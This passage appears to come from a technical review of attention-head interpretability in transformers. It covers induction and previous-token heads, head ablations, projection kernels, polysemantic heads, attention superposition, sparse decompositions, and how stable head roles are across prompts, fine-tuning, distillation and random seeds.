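Removing random heads for comparison shows whether the chosen heads matter more than others for a task. Researchers have to measure other tasks as well to find out whether the chosen heads matter only for that one. The knockout test by Tan and colleagues compared chosen heads with random ones on retrieval alone. Removing heads that the model needs for any coherent answer could also have hurt retrieval more than removing random ones.

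The other tasks must also be ones where general damage would lower the model's score. If the model already scored at chance on history questions, its score there would not fall, however much damage the removal did.

To test selectivity, *Head Pursuit* (2025) ranks heads in language and vision-language models by their relevance to a chosen concept, then edits selected heads. It uses the final decoding layer to interpret the heads' activations. Editing as few as 1 per cent of the heads could reliably suppress or strengthen the concept in the model's output. The tasks included answering questions, reducing toxic language, classifying images and writing captions.

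Strengthening a concept is better evidence than suppressing it, because general damage could remove a concept from the output but is unlikely to add one. Neither result shows that the head handles only that concept. A head might write towards colours in one caption and animals in another, and an edit aimed at colours would still work. Measuring how much the same edit changes outputs unrelated to the concept would test whether the head is selective.

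### From important heads to heads with roles

In 2019, Elena Voita and others linked the importance of heads in a translation model to their roles. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training the model with a penalty on open gates, which closed the gates of the heads whose removal would do the least harm. On English-to-Russian translation, they could remove 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lose only 0.15 BLEU points. The heads with recognisable roles tended to be removed last.

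They identified three roles. Positional heads attended to a neighbouring word, syntactic heads attended to a word in a particular grammatical relation (such as the subject of a verb), and rare-word heads attended to the least common word in the sentence. Tan and colleagues still cite this work as evidence that heads are meaningful functional units.

The surviving heads do not necessarily show how the original model divided up the work. Training continued while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could adapt and take over from the removed ones. Causal head gating, a more recent method from Nam and colleagues, avoids this problem by keeping the model's own parameters fixed. The three roles also describe only which tokens a head attends to, not what it outputs.

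### Previous-token and induction heads

Induction heads are a clearer example of a function because there is a step-by-step account of how they work. They continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes which token it found there. The position of B now carries the information that A came before it.
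2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry this information, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit.

The two heads are linked through the induction head's keys, whereas in the invented model head B affects head C through head C's values. A single attention layer cannot do this, because the key at token B's position would depend only on that token and its position. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) repeated an earlier demonstration by Elhage and colleagues that the two kinds of heads are linked in the weights of a two-layer model.

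Researchers look for induction heads with the prefix-matching score. They generate T random tokens, repeat the sequence once and measure how much attention each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence. One way to write this is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=T+1}^{2T} \alpha_{t,\,t-T+1}$$

A head that always attends to the predicted position scores 1. With 50 random tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores about 0.014. Random tokens are useful because they contain no grammar or common phrases that hint at what comes next, but they also leave out looser matches between words that are only similar.

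The score tests only the second step. A head could attend to the right token and write nothing, as head A does with the first token in the invented model. To show that a head is an induction head, researchers also have to check that it raises the logit of the token it attends to and that removing it makes the model worse at continuing repeated sequences.

The label also depends on a cut-off. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest induction scores and added the label to those that did not already have another. This is a reasonable way to get a list, but it would produce ten candidates in any model with at least ten heads, even if no head continued sequences well.

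### Heads that check Sudoku rules

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) tested what heads read, what they write and what happens without them. They trained a transformer with eight layers of eight heads on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. Each placement token stands for one digit in one cell, so the rules of Sudoku determine which of the 729 possible placements are illegal at any point.

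Kniazev and Fijalkow first averaged the attention weights at the end of the clues. Many heads in the middle layers attended mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box or a group of three neighbouring columns. They then used direct logit attribution to measure what the heads contributed to the logits. A head that attended to a column lowered the logits for placing a digit anywhere in that column if the digit was already there, and raised them if it was absent.

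If this account is right, removing a head should make illegal placements more likely in its own part of the grid and nowhere else. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this by mean ablation, replacing the outputs of three heads at the end of the clues with their averages over 1,280 other puzzles. They measured how the logits of illegal placements changed, using as a control a region of the same type that the head did not specialise in.

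| Head | Its region | Change in its region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.937 | −0.108 |

Ablating head 6 of layer 4 raised the logits of illegal placements in the head's own region and slightly lowered them in the control region. If the ablation had simply disrupted the model, illegal placements would probably have become more likely in both regions. From the figure of 1.426 alone, we could not tell whether the head checks columns 4 to 6 or supports the model's knowledge of the rules in general.

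The three results fit together, but they cover only three heads in one model. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not explain how the QK circuits determine which part of the grid each head attends to. Several heads share some regions, so a single head is not always responsible for a rule. The ablation test measured logits, and a rise of 1.4 in the logit of an illegal placement does not mean that the model would make that placement. Researchers can use Sudoku's explicit rules to work out what to look for, but they can rarely make such exact predictions about ordinary text.

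### Comparing heads by their weights

All the measures so far depend on the texts or puzzles run through the model. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead compare the heads' learned weight matrices, which are the same for every input. A head can write only to a subspace of the residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices determine which directions it can read. If one head writes in directions that a later head reads, the first can affect the second.

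The projection kernel measures how far two such subspaces overlap. To calculate it, we find the direction in each subspace that comes closest to a direction in the other and record the angle between them. We then repeat this with directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the subspaces have m dimensions and the angles are $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$, the kernel is

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2$$

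The columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The kernel is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and m when they are identical. For example, two planes that meet at a right angle share one line, so their kernel is 1.

In the invented model, each head reads and writes at most one of the three coordinates at the current position. The kernel is 1 between B's output and C's value input, because B writes y and C reads y. It is also 1 between C's output and D's value input. It is 0 between A's output and the value input of either later head, because neither reads z. The kernel shows the link from B to C that direct attribution missed.

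The projection kernel does not measure how much passes through the link between two heads. Heads B and C would still have a kernel of 1 if B wrote 0.003 instead of 3, or if C never attended to the position where B wrote. The kernel is deliberately independent of size because the older composition score, which Elhage and colleagues used for the same purpose, gives more weight to directions in which the matrices have large effects, so a few of these can dominate the result. In the two-layer model, the projection kernel was large for exactly two pairs of heads, which linked the two leading previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs.

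As with concentration, we need a baseline from unrelated subspaces. GPT-2 small has 64-dimensional heads in a 768-dimensional stream, and two random subspaces of this size have an average kernel of 64²/768, or about 5.3. Yamagiwa and colleagues derived a formula for the standard deviation, which gives about 0.11 here. They advise caution in using it for significance tests, because even the kernels closest to the baseline varied noticeably more than it predicts.

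They also tested whether the projection kernel could find the heads with known roles in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by the overlap between the earlier head's output and the later head's inputs, then checked whether labelled heads came near the top. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.25, because 36 of the 144 heads had labels. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The kernel also did better than the composition score in two other small models.

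This is a clear improvement, but far from a reliable way to identify a head's role. The kernel found strong links from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and two of its backups, which matches the published circuit. It missed the known links from the heads that detect repeated names to the S-inhibition heads. It also ignores MLPs, so it can't detect a connection if an MLP transforms one head's output before it reaches another head.

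The kernel can help researchers choose which heads to examine, though Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly identify what a head does. In GPT-2 small, they found that head 4.7 had unusually strong links with many earlier and later heads, so they suspected that it read from its own position and passed information on. They then checked its attention and found that each token attended mainly to itself. They could not yet say how much the head adds to what the residual stream already carries forward.

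## Can one head do several jobs, or several heads share one?

A profile gives each head one number, which works only if the head is the right unit to measure. If a head has several unrelated jobs, the number mixes them together. When several heads share a job, none of their scores shows how much the job matters. Suppose we replaced head C in the invented model with two heads that each write 1.5 to x. The logit would still be 1.8, but each new head would have a direct contribution of 1.5 instead of 3, and removing one would lower the logit by 0.9 instead of 1.8. A search for heads that contribute at least 2 would find C in the original model but neither of the new heads, although both models compute the same answer in the same way.

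### Four heads on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues built their tool, HeadVis, to study what a head does across all kinds of text rather than on one task. It shows where a head attends in many examples. It also splits the attention score into features, which are directions in the residual stream that each correspond to a recognisable property of the text. If the stream is roughly $\sum_i a_i f_i$ at the query position and $\sum_j b_j f_j$ at the key position, the score before scaling and softmax is

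$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \,(W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K f_j)$$

Each term is the part of the score that comes from one pair of features. A similar sum for the OV circuit links the features a head reads to those it writes. Luger and colleagues applied these tools to four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

One head that Luger and colleagues examined performs a loose kind of induction. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then copied the line break as a literal induction head would. The strongest pair of features matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. Other heads matched words across languages, or matched "aunt" with "uncle". HeadVis's induction score resembles the prefix-matching score but uses ordinary text instead of random tokens. It finds heads that copy literally, mostly in early layers, and doesn't count the match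 in the poem because "gleam" had not occurred before. A low induction score therefore doesn't rule out induction, and a large output norm would have shown only that the head was writing something.

Earlier work had described the second head, in an early layer, as helping the model measure line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it also links the two parts of a split year, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776", and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". A removal score measured on line breaking could be large without revealing the other two jobs, and an average over ordinary text would combine all three.

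To check whether the three behaviours also differed inside the head, the researchers took the token pairs for which its output was largest. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the queries, keys and outputs. In each set, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention score.

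Even a correct label can be too broad. The features behind the year behaviour suggested that the behaviour covered every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each of these years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had shown this limit.

The third head had been described as answering multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. Removing it on such questions could still easily have confirmed the description. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. The head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. It did this in a quiz, a dialogue and a piece of code that classified sentiment, using different features each time.

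Luger and colleagues then multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to a similar direction. These features also marked relevant content of various kinds, although they were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years. The researchers' best guess from this is that the answer-selection head has one broad job. They are not fully convinced, because they studied only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest, since "attends to relevant content" could fit a great many heads.

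The fourth head seems to attend to items that don't match, although its top tokens suggest a head for geography because it attends mostly between places, with some people and teams. From "Madrid", for example, it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. To test this, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, when one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with about 20 per cent expected if its attention didn't depend on the country.

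The weights show how this same-set suppression works. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After multiplication by the query and key matrices (and subtraction of the averages), that similarity falls to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and cities in other countries is close to zero.

The rule only partly explains the head's ordinary examples. Some involve no places, and others have no odd one out. In the passage where the head attended from "Ivory" to a word carrying information about Zambia, the attention weight was 0.87. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia lowered the weight to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But replacing Ivory Coast with each of the 51 other African countries gave a median weight of only 0.27. A mismatch between countries raises the attention, but something else must account for much of the original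 0.87.

### Why a head differs from a neuron

The line-width head is polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours. Researchers already knew of polysemantic neurons in MLPs, which they usually explain by superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as few features are active at once.

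A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If it responds to both Korean text and academic citations, its output points the same way in both cases, and later components need other neurons to tell the two apart. A head's output can point in as many independent directions as its values have entries (64 in GPT-2 small). It could write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in a perpendicular one, and later components could read either from this head alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, but they have not determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

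The contrast with neurons has exceptions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron that responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" in "diplomacy", with no other neuron active to distinguish the two. The model used the strength of the response instead, predicting words like "was" after a weak one and "acy" after a strong one. But this was a one-layer model that Anthropic had trained to use very few neurons at a time, which severely reduced its performance.

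If a polysemantic head writes its behaviours in separate directions, we can compute a contribution score for each behaviour by projecting the head's output onto that behaviour's direction. If the directions overlap, we also need the outputs of other heads to score a behaviour correctly.

### Attention superposition in toy models

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one behaviour is spread over several heads and we cannot read it from any one of them. The same issue of *Circuits Updates* describes a toy model of it, for which Anthropic created five imaginary heads, each with a sparse attention pattern $A_i$ and a sparse OV matrix $W_i$. The target was the sum of their outputs on random inputs X, with negative numbers set to zero. The model had to reproduce the target with only two heads by learning how much of each imaginary head to mix into each real one.

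Let $m_i$ be the pair of numbers giving the share of imaginary head i in the two real heads. Since the model uses the same shares for the patterns and the OV matrices, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X W_j$$

before negative numbers are set to zero. The terms with i = j are the ones the model needs. The others are interference, in which the attention pattern of one imaginary head moves the information that belongs to another. There would be no interference if all the $m_i$ were perpendicular, but a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the five were evenly spaced around a circle, for example, neighbours would interfere with a weight of 0.31. The cost is low when most of the unwanted terms are close to zero, and Anthropic tended not to see superposition when the OV matrices were dense.

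This model is given the attention patterns and can mix them freely, even with negative shares, whereas a real head has to compute its own pattern. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) comes closer to a real head by training a small model with softmax attention on several regression tasks. With two tasks and four heads, each task got its own pair of heads, but with three heads, all of them worked on both tasks.

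In a small transformer that learns from examples in its prompt, the average attention that second-layer heads gave to the correct token levelled off around 0.8, and the heads' effects were not additive. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests superposition as the reason, but the evidence is preliminary, and self-repair can also make effects non-additive.

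### Replacing heads with smaller units

If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for each attention layer of GPT-2 small. Its input z joins the results of all the layer's heads end to end, before the output matrix, and it rewrites them as

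$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature i, $f_i$ is its activation (zero for most features), b is a constant and ε is the error. Each $d_i$ has one section $d_{i,k}$ for each head k, so a feature can span several heads. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is

$$\frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{k'} \|d_{i,k'}\|}$$

On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's result with its reconstruction did between 1 and 24 per cent as much damage as setting it to zero. This comparison favours the reconstructions, because setting a result to zero is so harsh. The researchers inspected 30 random features per layer and could interpret 80 per cent of them. In one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, they could interpret 66 per cent, and 90 features were active at a time.

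Kissane and colleagues then inspected the ten features with the largest share in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic. The autoencoders also helped explain why the model has several induction heads that look redundant. Some mainly continue a sequence after a long match with earlier text, while others need only a short one.

A sparse autoencoder shows what the heads wrote but not why they attended where they did. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, tries to cover both. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a much wider attention layer to predict the original layer's output from the same input. Each Lorsa unit h works like a small head that computes a single number at each position,

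$$z_t^{h} = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}^{h}\,(w_v^{h} \cdot x_j)$$

and writes it along one fixed direction. Only the units with the largest values contribute. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replaced the original 32 heads, with 128 active per token.

Using Lorsa, He and colleagues found units for induction, for continuing number sequences and for attention sinks, as well as arithmetic units that together identify a number. In the prompt "36+62=", one unit responded to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. In Pythia-160M, they had another language model describe the units and then used those descriptions to predict the units' activity. Lorsa's units scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

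The units are not fully independent, because groups of them share a QK circuit. He and colleagues introduced this sharing to save parameters, since performance dropped when they instead gave the units smaller queries and keys than the original heads. The Pythia version has about 6,000 units per layer but only 96 separate QK circuits. Most units were also inactive, despite efforts to find better training settings.

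### Do real heads share a behaviour?

To find out how much the original heads overlap, He and colleagues counted how many of them it took to account for 90 per cent of each Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M. About half the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (Their main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at 25 per cent, which matches only the last group.)

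Sharing in this sense doesn't establish superposition. One unit, which predicts "you" by induction, draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 in layer 5. Both are induction heads, so we could have found this behaviour in either. The 90 per cent threshold also means a unit counts as shared even if one head supplies 85 per cent of it.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the attention superposition hypothesis by training what they call multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. These learn features that move between positions, each using its own mixture of the attention patterns in a layer. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers call this a moderate update towards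 attention superposition. The evidence is indirect, because a free mixture can fit better simply by having more adjustable numbers, and it can also subtract one head's pattern from another's, which the model's own heads can't do.

*HeadVis*, which shares several authors with that work, is more cautious. In May 2026 Luger and colleagues suspected that some behaviours were spread over several heads, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. As an example, they would want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are studied together. Factual recall had seemed promising because models probably know more kinds of facts than they have heads, but *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that the models it studied did not use the expected mechanism enough to support the idea.

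The strongest candidate had appeared a month before *HeadVis*, in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the subcomponents so that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be switched off in any combination, even one chosen to do the most harm. The query matrices of a layer's heads form one large matrix, so a subcomponent can span several heads.

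Head 1 in layer 1 of this model gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so it would normally be labelled a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token and both present in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attended strongly to them, and ablating any other query subcomponent had no such effect. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, though the evidence for this is weak.

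The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks, again in most of the layer's heads. Head 1 therefore has more than one job, and other heads share the job we would have named it after. Other behaviours are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, attention from verbs like "is" back to "it" happens mainly in head 3, with a little in head 5.

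This is good evidence that a behaviour can be spread over several heads in a trained language model, but it does not meet Luger and colleagues' standard, because the previous-token behaviour is easy to see in head 1 alone. Bushnaq and colleagues also prefer to reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that spread computations over a smaller number of heads, and they do not claim to have shown that here.

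### When smaller units split one behaviour

Sparse autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all use units that write along a single direction, which makes their OV circuits rank 1. Luger and colleagues object that this can split up behaviours that are better understood as one. Each token an induction head might copy requires a different direction. A rank-1 unit can write only one, so these methods need many units to describe a single copying rule.

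The published results fit this objection. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a particular token. One of them predicts "board" after "black" if "blackboard" appeared earlier in the text. Lorsa has separate induction units for "you", for surnames and for abbreviations. These could all be genuine parts of the model's computation, but the method would produce an equally long list if the model had one general copying rule that the method could only describe token by token.

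The objection also applies to the estimate that 90 per cent of heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder would probably describe the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with separate features for quiz answers, sentiment labels and speakers. Someone who saw only those features could reasonably call the head polysemantic. Luger and colleagues also compared how the head's key matrix treats them, and they lean towards the view that the head has a single behaviour.

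One remedy is to group the small units again. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that used similar mixtures of heads, and found clusters for induction and for predicting delimiters. The cluster sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, however many clusters they asked for, although they had expected many small clusters for simple behaviours and a few large ones for copying. Their results therefore show no natural size at which to stop splitting, and the number of jobs we count in a head depends partly on how finely we divide them.

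## Does a profile hold for other inputs and retrained models?

A profile comes from particular prompts and one trained model. It may change if we reword the prompts, fine-tune or compress the model, or retrain the same architecture from different random starting values (another seed). We need to test each change separately, because a head that keeps its role after fine-tuning may have no counterpart in a model trained from another seed.

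### New prompts for the same task

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored the connections between components rather than whole heads, and called the highest-scoring connections a circuit. For each prompt template, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set and compared the resulting circuits. A standard gradient method selected noticeably different connections from sample to sample. Their own method, which weights the gradient at each step by how much the activation changes there, gave circuits that agreed as well or better across samples, so some of the instability came from the scoring method rather than the model.

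Rewording the prompts was a bigger problem. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues studied the choice between singular and plural verbs after phrases like "The book on the table". The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Head scores may vary less than circuits do, since two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently.

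Averaging over templates doesn't solve the problem, because the average hides which heads contribute on each template. Suppose one head scores 2 on half of the templates and 0 on the rest, and another head does the reverse. Both average 1, so the two heads appear to work together in the profile even though the model never uses both on the same prompt.

### The same concept in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the prompts more. They presented each of seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in all, and scored the heads of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways.

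The first score measures causal effect by activation patching. A corrupted prompt pairs words that have no consistent relation, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". The researchers replaced one head's output on this prompt with its average output $\bar{o}$ on intact prompts and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

$$\text{AIE}^{(l,h)} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[P\left(y \mid \tilde p;\; o^{(l,h)} \leftarrow \bar{o}^{(l,h)}\right) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\right]$$

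The expectation is an average over the corrupted prompts $\tilde p$ in all formats.

The second score measures whether a head represents a concept the same way across formats. For every pair of prompts i and j, the researchers computed the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ of the head's outputs. They set $D_{ij}$ to 1 if the prompts shared a concept, regardless of format, and to 0 otherwise. The score is the rank correlation between S and D, so it is high when a head writes similar vectors for antonyms in English, in French and in multiple-choice questions.

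The two scores selected mostly different heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads by each score had none in common, and the top 100 had six. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 100 had 28 in common, whereas two random lists would share about ten. The scores are therefore related, but heads that represent a concept consistently usually aren't the ones that patching identifies as important.

Opiełka and colleagues also ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-70B by causal effect in each format separately. These rankings show how much a causal profile changes between formats, which the disagreement between the two measures can't show. Only three heads were in the top ten for all three formats. Six of the top ten for multiple-choice questions were in neither of the open-ended top tens, so a profile computed only on open-ended prompts would have missed them.

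Even the three shared heads wrote nearly perpendicular vectors for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. So a head can score high in both formats even though its outputs are almost completely different.

Opiełka and colleagues also copied activations from one format into another. The five heads with the largest effects included between one and four of the original top five by causal score, and none of the top five by similarity. The researchers conclude that the heads with high causal scores drive the task in every format. The evidence for multiple choice is weak, because copying open-ended activations into multiple-choice prompts raised the correct answer's probability by at most 1 or 2 percentage points, while the largest effects in the other combinations were between 12 and 41 points.

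Heads with low causal scores could still influence the output when the researchers amplified the heads' outputs. In one test, a prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty →". Adding the similarity-selected heads' outputs from multiple-choice antonym questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. Adding the causally selected heads' outputs from the same questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which belongs to the multiple-choice format. Because the researchers had multiplied these outputs by ten, the test shows that the model can use the information but doesn't show whether it normally does.

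### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues from a model's existing weights, so each head keeps its number and we can compare its scores before and after. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with versions tuned to follow instructions. They gave the models false statements, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and checked whether the models followed these or the facts learned in training. The original models followed the false statement on 65 to 87 per cent of prompts, and the tuned ones on 22 to 37 per cent.

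Fine-tuning hardly changed which heads most affected the decision. Pandere and colleagues scored each head by how strongly a small change in its output affected the false answer's lead over the true one. The rankings before and after tuning correlated at 0.82 to 0.91, and eight or nine of the top ten heads were the same. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning barely changes attention behaviour. In all three models, the connections between components overlapped less before and after tuning than the heads did.

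The ranking of heads can therefore stay stable while behaviour changes. Pandere and colleagues expect tools developed on an original model to transfer to its tuned version. That is reasonable for finding the heads but not for predicting the size of an effect. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the false statement lowered the rate at which the original models followed it by 31 to 83 percentage points. The effect was smaller in the tuned models, at least partly because they already followed few false statements.

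Training on a task can make the same heads more important to it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on IOI prompts and found that ablating the original circuit's heads changed the logit difference much more than it had before fine-tuning. We can't find such heads just by looking for where training changed the model most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found, across four models and six datasets, that the layers whose attention changed most were not necessarily the most important ones.

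The leading heads can change over a full training run even when performance doesn't. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed the heads that carry singular or plural information to the verb. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 led early on, but 13.7 had overtaken them by step 18,000 and stayed ahead until training ended at step 143,000. No model examined had the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behaviour had stabilised.

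### After distillation

Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher model. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared twelve-layer GPT-2 small with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on the IOI task and a "greater-than" task. In the second task, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour numbers above 32.

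| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IOI accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| IOI logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability of a later year | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On IOI, the student scored below chance at choosing between the two names because it tended to predict the repeated one. No component contributed much towards the correct name. On the greater-than task, the student kept most of the teacher's ability. The teacher's head 9.1, which compares the years, closely matched the student's head 4.1, and their attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945.

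Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping of the head into a shallower model. But the student's layers began as copies of every other teacher layer, and both heads are head 1 in their layers. If the student's layer 4 began as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, distillation may only have preserved a head that was already there.

Matching layers by number is also misleading here. The attention patterns had an average similarity of 0.63 between layers with the same number and 0.89 between layers at the same relative depth. In their IOI patching tests, however, the researchers treated GPT-2's heads in layers 0 to 5 as available in the student and all later heads as missing. Some of the student heads they patched may therefore have corresponded only weakly to the GPT-2 heads of the same number.

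They suggest that IOI failed because its circuit needs more layers than the student has, which is plausible but hard to establish from two tasks and one pair of models. In the search for replacement name movers, the attention patterns of some student heads correlated at up to 0.78 with those of the teacher's heads, yet none of the matches reproduced the preference for the indirect object.

### Matching heads between seeds

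The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so heads with the same number in models trained from different seeds need not correspond, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Suppose we retrained the invented model and heads A and B came out in the opposite order. If we compared heads by number, the effect of removing the first head would rise from 0 to 1.8 and the effect of removing the second would fall from 1.8 to 0, even though the two models compute exactly the same thing.

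Trott measured attention to the previous token in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. In all of them, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps. The layer where these heads formed varied more than the timing. In the smallest model, it tended to be layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott did not test what the heads contribute to predictions.

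To compare individual heads, researchers first have to match them. The raw weight matrices are no help, because we can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in its key matrix without changing the head's attention. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, therefore compare the combined matrices of the QK and OV circuits. Each model also uses its own directions in the residual stream, so they first find the rotation G that best aligns the two streams. The cost of matching head i in one model to head j in the other is

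$$C_{ij} = \left\|M^{QK}_{i} - G^{\top} M'^{QK}_{j} G\right\|_F^2 + \left\|M^{OV}_{i} - G^{\top} M'^{OV}_{j} G\right\|_F^2$$

where M and M′ are the combined matrices of the two models. Li and Shen choose the one-to-one matching within each layer that has the lowest total cost. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) also matches heads one to one by their weights, while *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) matches them by correlating their activations. These papers match heads in order to combine models, but a researcher could use the same methods to compare profiles.

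### How stable are heads across seeds?

Bali, Stanley and colleagues ran the most extensive test in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (February 2026), matching heads by where they attend. They trained 24 small configurations 50 times each, combining 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, models with or without MLPs, and two optimisers. They also trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture five times with each optimiser, for a total of 1,210 models.

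They took one model m as a reference and compared each of its heads with every head in the same layer of another model n. For each prompt p, they laid out a head's table of attention weights as one long vector $A(p)$ and computed its cosine similarity with the other head's vector. They averaged over 100 prompts, kept the best match, and averaged again over the other N − 1 models:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\; \max_j\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A_i^{m}(p),\, A_j^{n}(p)\right)$$

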